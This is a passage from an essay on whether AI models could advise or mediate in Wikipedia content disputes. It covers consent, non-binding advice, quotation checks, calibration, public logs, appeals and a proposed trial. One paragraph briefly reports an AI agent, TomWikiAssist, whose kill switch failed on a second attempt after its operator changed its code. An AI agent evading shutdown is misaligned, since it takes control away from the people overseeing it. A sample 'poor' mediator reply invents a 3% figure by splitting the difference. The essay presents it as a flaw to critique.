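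The interviews took place between May and September 2025, and X admitted its first AI writer only that September, so the interviewees were mostly describing what they expected. Fact-checkers also have a stake in the answer, since Meta has moved from paying them in the United States to using community notes. But many already used AI in their own work, so they weren't objecting to the technology itself.

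Bozkurt and colleagues propose that AI sort incoming posts, that contributors write notes on the simple ones, and that professionals investigate claims that are complex or could do serious harm. This would make good use of scarce experts, but if the model wrongly classed a claim as simple, no expert might ever see it. Their design lets contributors pass a claim up to the professionals, and an AI mediator needs a similar way for people to reach a human.

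### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a model is right in 95% of disputes and rules against Ana. She can't tell whether her case is among the 5% it gets wrong. If she had a chance to take part in the decision, can read the reasons for it and can appeal, she has grounds for accepting it even though she still disagrees. According to this argument from legitimacy, accuracy alone doesn't give a model the authority to settle a dispute.

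Wikipedia treats its closers in roughly this way. According to its essay on closing discussions, the community will normally accept a closer's judgement if it is reasonable, but the contents of the discussion must fully justify any discretion the closer uses. A closer who reached the right answer for a reason nobody had raised would therefore have overstepped. The closer's authority comes from the discussion, so expertise in traffic would not add to it.

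Ana, or anyone who agrees with her, can change the sentence back tomorrow. A decision lasts on a wiki only if enough people are willing to defend it, and people are probably more willing to defend a decision they had a say in.

People accept some results solely because they are accurate. For example, nobody asks to take part in a text search, because anyone can repeat it and get the same result. A model could reasonably have this kind of authority over whether a quotation appears in the council's report, but not over how much space the roadworks theory deserves, because Ana and Ben have no similar check that they would both trust.

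A defender of AI arbiters can reply that Wikipedia's own procedures often fail this test. Many requests for comment have gone stale without a decision. The version already in the article then usually stays, and Ben has no decision to appeal. Wales estimates that Wikipedia has 60,000 to 80,000 regular editors worldwide and that about 5,000 very active ones do most of the work. A newcomer may be arguing with people who know all the rules and have known each other for years.

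Being allowed to take part does little for editors if the people who dominate a page can ignore what they write. Trouble can also affect a whole community. The Signpost (2026) reports that six editors of the Serbian Wikipedia were banned after a controversy about political bias.

This reply is right about the people Wikipedia leaves out, but it gives little support for using an AI arbiter. Somebody has to choose the model and write its instructions. On a wiki that a small group dominates, that group would probably do both, and could then present its own preferences as the verdict of a neutral machine.

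The reply is a much better argument for an AI adviser. If a model publicly quotes the line about twelve junctions, a newcomer can point to it, and the regulars have to answer it or look evasive. Advice would be most valuable in disputes that no volunteer wants to take on and that would otherwise get no response. Editors seem to want more help of this kind. Bri and colleagues report that a proposal to revive informal mediation led to a recommendation for "mid-level informal mediation" at the dispute resolution noticeboard.

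### Consent, and advice that binds nobody

An AI mediator should begin only when the people in the dispute have agreed to it. Wikipedia's old Mediation Committee also depended on the parties' agreement, because people rarely keep to a compromise they were pushed into. But one editor's refusal shouldn't block all help. Someone who doesn't want a model should get a human volunteer instead, without being put at a disadvantage. A wiki can check for a disadvantage by comparing how long people wait, and how their disputes end, when they accept the model and when they refuse it.

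The model's advice should not be binding. Wikipedia's page on using neural network language models already recommends treating a model's answer as a "second opinion" on what to edit. This is easier to write into a rule than to achieve. One editor with twenty years' experience told Zhou and colleagues that a new user would just "accept, accept, accept" a model's suggestions.

A wiki could measure how readily editors follow a model's advice by running practice disputes in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong. If newcomers follow 80% of the bad advice and experienced editors follow 20%, the advice is close to binding for newcomers. Editors might defer less if they write down their own view before seeing the model's, and the wiki could test this in the same practice disputes.

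### Quotations, uncertainty and one-sided evidence

A good mediator would quote the passage that supports each claim it makes about a source. Ross says that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when linking a particular claim to a particular source. The volunteers' citation checkers do better but still make many mistakes, and a quotation would let Ana and Ben catch them.

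Software can test whether every quotation appears in its source, and anything below 100% should count as a failure. A real quotation can still mislead if its author retracts it in the next sentence, so editors should read the surrounding page for a random sample of quotations. They should also check which sources the model never opened. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history and has students edit Wikipedia, finds that chatbots favour free web pages over authoritative books and scholarship behind paywalls.

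The mediator should also state how sure it is, and why. One fact-checker told Bozkurt and colleagues that AI can sound persuasive and confident even when it is inaccurate. The statement "no citywide figure seems to exist" depends on how well the model searched, unlike "the report gives no citywide figure". If a model marks 200 statements as 90% certain, about 180 should be right. If only 150 are, Ana and Ben should treat its "90%" as 75%.

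When the evidence is one-sided, a good mediator has to say so. Splitting the difference rewards whoever starts from the more extreme position, even though it gives each person something. If Ben claimed a 20% fall and Ana claimed none, a model that took the midpoint would settle on 10%, and Ben could raise that to 15% by claiming 30%.

Testers can give a model three versions of the same dispute. In the first, Ana and Ben each have one independent study. In the second, Ben has five independent studies and Ana still has one. In the third, Ana has her study and Ben has five newspaper articles that all repeat the same press release. The model's advice should move towards Ben in the second version but not in the third.

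### Stating both cases and what remains in dispute

Before giving any advice, the mediator should state each side's best case in words that side accepts. If Ana thinks the model has misunderstood her, she has no reason to listen to its advice. Wales told Thoma about a young Wikipedia volunteer in Taiwan who had been taught as a child that people in mainland China were brainwashed. After working with editors from the mainland, he still disagreed with them on many issues but could understand where their views came from. It would be a good result if Ana and Ben came to understand each other in this way, even if they never agreed about the charge.

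To test whether a model has described a dispute fairly, a wiki should ask each person whether the model's account of their view is fair. It should report the two sides' answers separately, because an average can hide a slant. If 90% of people who support congestion charges accept the model's account of their view and only 60% of opponents do, the average of 75% looks acceptable even though the opponents have good reason to complain.

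The mediator should also separate questions of fact from questions of values and of Wikipedia policy. How many cars crossed a junction is a question of fact. Whether it is fair to charge cleaners who drive to work at night is a question of values, and the article can report others' views on it but shouldn't answer it. Whether a columnist's opinion deserves a mention is a question of policy. People often argue about all three at once, even though evidence about one won't settle another.

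To test this, experienced editors could label each sentence of the model's advice as fact, value or policy without seeing the model's labels. The most serious mistakes are value judgements presented as facts. Some sentences will be borderline, since even the choice of which facts to count can reflect somebody's values, so the editors should also record how often they disagree.

The mediator's summary should show any disagreement that remains. A summary that makes Ana and Ben sound closer than they are may please the volunteer who reads it, but the argument will start again as soon as one of them edits the article. A simple test is to show the summary to someone who hasn't read the discussion and ask what is still in dispute. If that person misses a point that Ana or Ben would list, the summary didn't make it clear.

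### Choosing, recording and correcting the model

Ana and Ben should be able to choose the model, because people may reject advice from a company they distrust, as partisans did with Grok's fact-checks. They should choose together, before either has seen any advice, or each will pick whichever model agrees with them. If they can't agree on one, the wiki could run two and show both answers. Testers should swap the names and sides in a dispute to see whether a model's advice changes.

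A public log should record which model and version gave the advice, its instructions, the sources it opened and exactly what it wrote. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* shows why the version matters. It describes a kill switch that worked on an AI agent once and failed the second time. An editor searched the history of the agent's code and found evidence that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Without that history, nobody on Wikipedia could have explained the difference. An outsider can test a log by picking fifty old entries at random and checking that they still match the advice people received.

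A public log conflicts with one of the better ideas in the old system, the Mediation Committee's rules against using what people said in mediation against them in arbitration. People are more willing to concede a point in private. On a wiki, the simplest solution is for the model to work only from public comments, since almost all of the argument is already on the talk page. People will be somewhat less frank, but a private channel would let Ana tell the model things about Ben that he could never answer.

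Editors should also be able to appeal to a person who can correct the model or remove it from a dispute, which Grokipedia's contributors can't do. Even if people can ignore the model's advice, other editors may quote it for years, and a false statement about a source would do damage for as long as it stayed up. A wiki can test its appeals process by planting a misquotation in a practice dispute and timing the correction. It should also publish how many appeals succeed, because a year with no successful appeals would mean either that the model is extraordinarily good or that nobody is really reading them.

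### A poor answer and a good one

Suppose Ana and Ben ask a model for help with their sentence. Ana's source is the newspaper column, which says that the charge "has failed drivers and shops" and that "any dip in traffic is down to the roadworks". Ben's is the council's report. A poor mediator might write this:

> Both editors raise valid points. The evidence is mixed, since the council reports a fall of 6% while critics say there was none. A balanced version would be: "The congestion charge has had mixed results, with traffic falling by about 3%."

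The model invented the 3% fall by splitting the difference between 6% and nothing. Nobody measured a fall of that size, so putting it in the article would break the policy against original research. The column never says that traffic stayed the same, and it partly acknowledges a dip. The answer is polite and short, and a stranger might well call it neutral, but it leaves out the twelve junctions, the one fact that could advance the argument.

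A better answer is longer:

> You both accept that the council counted fewer cars. Its report says on page 14: "Counts at the twelve monitored junctions fell by 6% in the first year." It has no figure for the rest of the city, so it supports "reduced traffic" only at those junctions. The column doesn't support "failed to reduce traffic" either. It says that the charge "has failed drivers and shops" and that "any dip in traffic is down to the roadworks". Ana seems concerned that the council is judging its own policy, so readers should know who did the counting. Ben seems concerned that the article denies a fall that somebody measured. Is that right, and is anything missing? You still disagree about the cause. The column gives no evidence that roadworks were responsible, and the report doesn't mention them. A search found no independent study of the first year, but two journal articles were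 behind paywalls, so there may be one. The article can't settle whether the charge was fair to drivers, because that is a question of values. You and other editors should decide whether the columnist's view deserves a mention, which is a question of weight under the NPOV policy. Could each of you write a sentence that gives the figure, the twelve junctions and who counted? You can ignore this advice, or ask for a volunteer instead.

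This reply tells Ana and Ben that their sentence goes beyond its source and shows them where to check. They can use the reply without breaking the guideline on generated text because it doesn't write the sentence for them. It also asks them a question, which the models in the Reddit study did less often than people.

The answer could still fail, because Ana may have a second objection she hasn't stated, or may not like hearing from a machine that her source doesn't say what she thought. The answer is also long for a dispute about one sentence, at more than 200 words. A volunteer could reasonably post only the first paragraph and wait for a reply.

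A good mediator should change its advice if the evidence changes. Suppose Ben gets past the paywall and finds that both journal articles are independent studies of the whole city, and that each attributes a fall of about 5% to the charge after allowing for roadworks. The mediator should then tell Ana plainly that the best sources contradict "failed to reduce traffic". It should keep her point about naming whoever did the counting, which is still valid, but it shouldn't offer her a weaker version of "failed" as a consolation.

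### A trial with real disputes

Nobody will know whether such advice helps until people in real disputes receive it. The Wikipedia information page rules out trials whose only purpose is to develop language models. A trial would therefore have to aim to help editors, and the community should approve it first through a request for comment.

Researchers could first test a model on old disputes, where its mistakes can't harm anyone. Experienced editors would check its quotations, its account of each side and its response to one-sided evidence. A model that invents quotations in these tests shouldn't proceed to the next stage.

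The main trial could run at the dispute resolution noticeboard. Once everyone in a dispute consents, a coin toss would decide whether the volunteer mediates alone or first receives a private briefing from the model. The volunteer would write every comment either way, which should satisfy the talk page rule. Both groups should use the same request form and word limit, since Steven Zhang's 2012 results suggest that changes like these may help on their own.

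An AI mediator should be judged mainly by whether the dispute ends in an accurate and stable text, since people may agree just because they are tired of arguing.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Sound and stable text (the main outcome) | After 90 days, editors have not gone back to undoing each other's changes, and a panel that doesn't know which group the dispute was in finds that the text fits the sources |
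| Fair treatment | Each person rates how well the mediator stated their position, with separate results for the two sides |
| Volunteers' work | Hours spent on each dispute, including time spent checking the model |
| Errors passed on | The share of the model's mistakes that the volunteer repeated |
| People leaving | The share of participants who stop editing within three months |

The number of disputes needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, a standard approximation is:

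disputes per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The trial would need about 167 disputes in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 65%, and about 384 in each to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. At twenty suitable disputes a month, the first trial would take about 17 months and the second more than three years. Several language editions could run the trial together to save time, but each would have to agree.

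The researchers should count every dispute in the group it was assigned to, even if someone later withdrew. Otherwise the model could look good just because the angriest people had left.

A smaller trial could test the model on disputes that no volunteer has taken up after a week, where it may matter most. Half would receive the model's advice directly, once a person had checked the quotations, and the other half would wait as they do now. Volunteers could still step into any of them. The trial would need a specific exemption from the talk page rule, since the model would be writing the comments.

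Newcomers' results should be reported separately in this second trial, because newcomers are the most likely to be shut out by a slow process dominated by regulars. If their disputes ended in sound text more often with the model's advice than without it, editors would have a good reason to relax the rule. If newcomers mostly accepted whatever the model wrote, the advice would in effect be a ruling, and the trial should stop.
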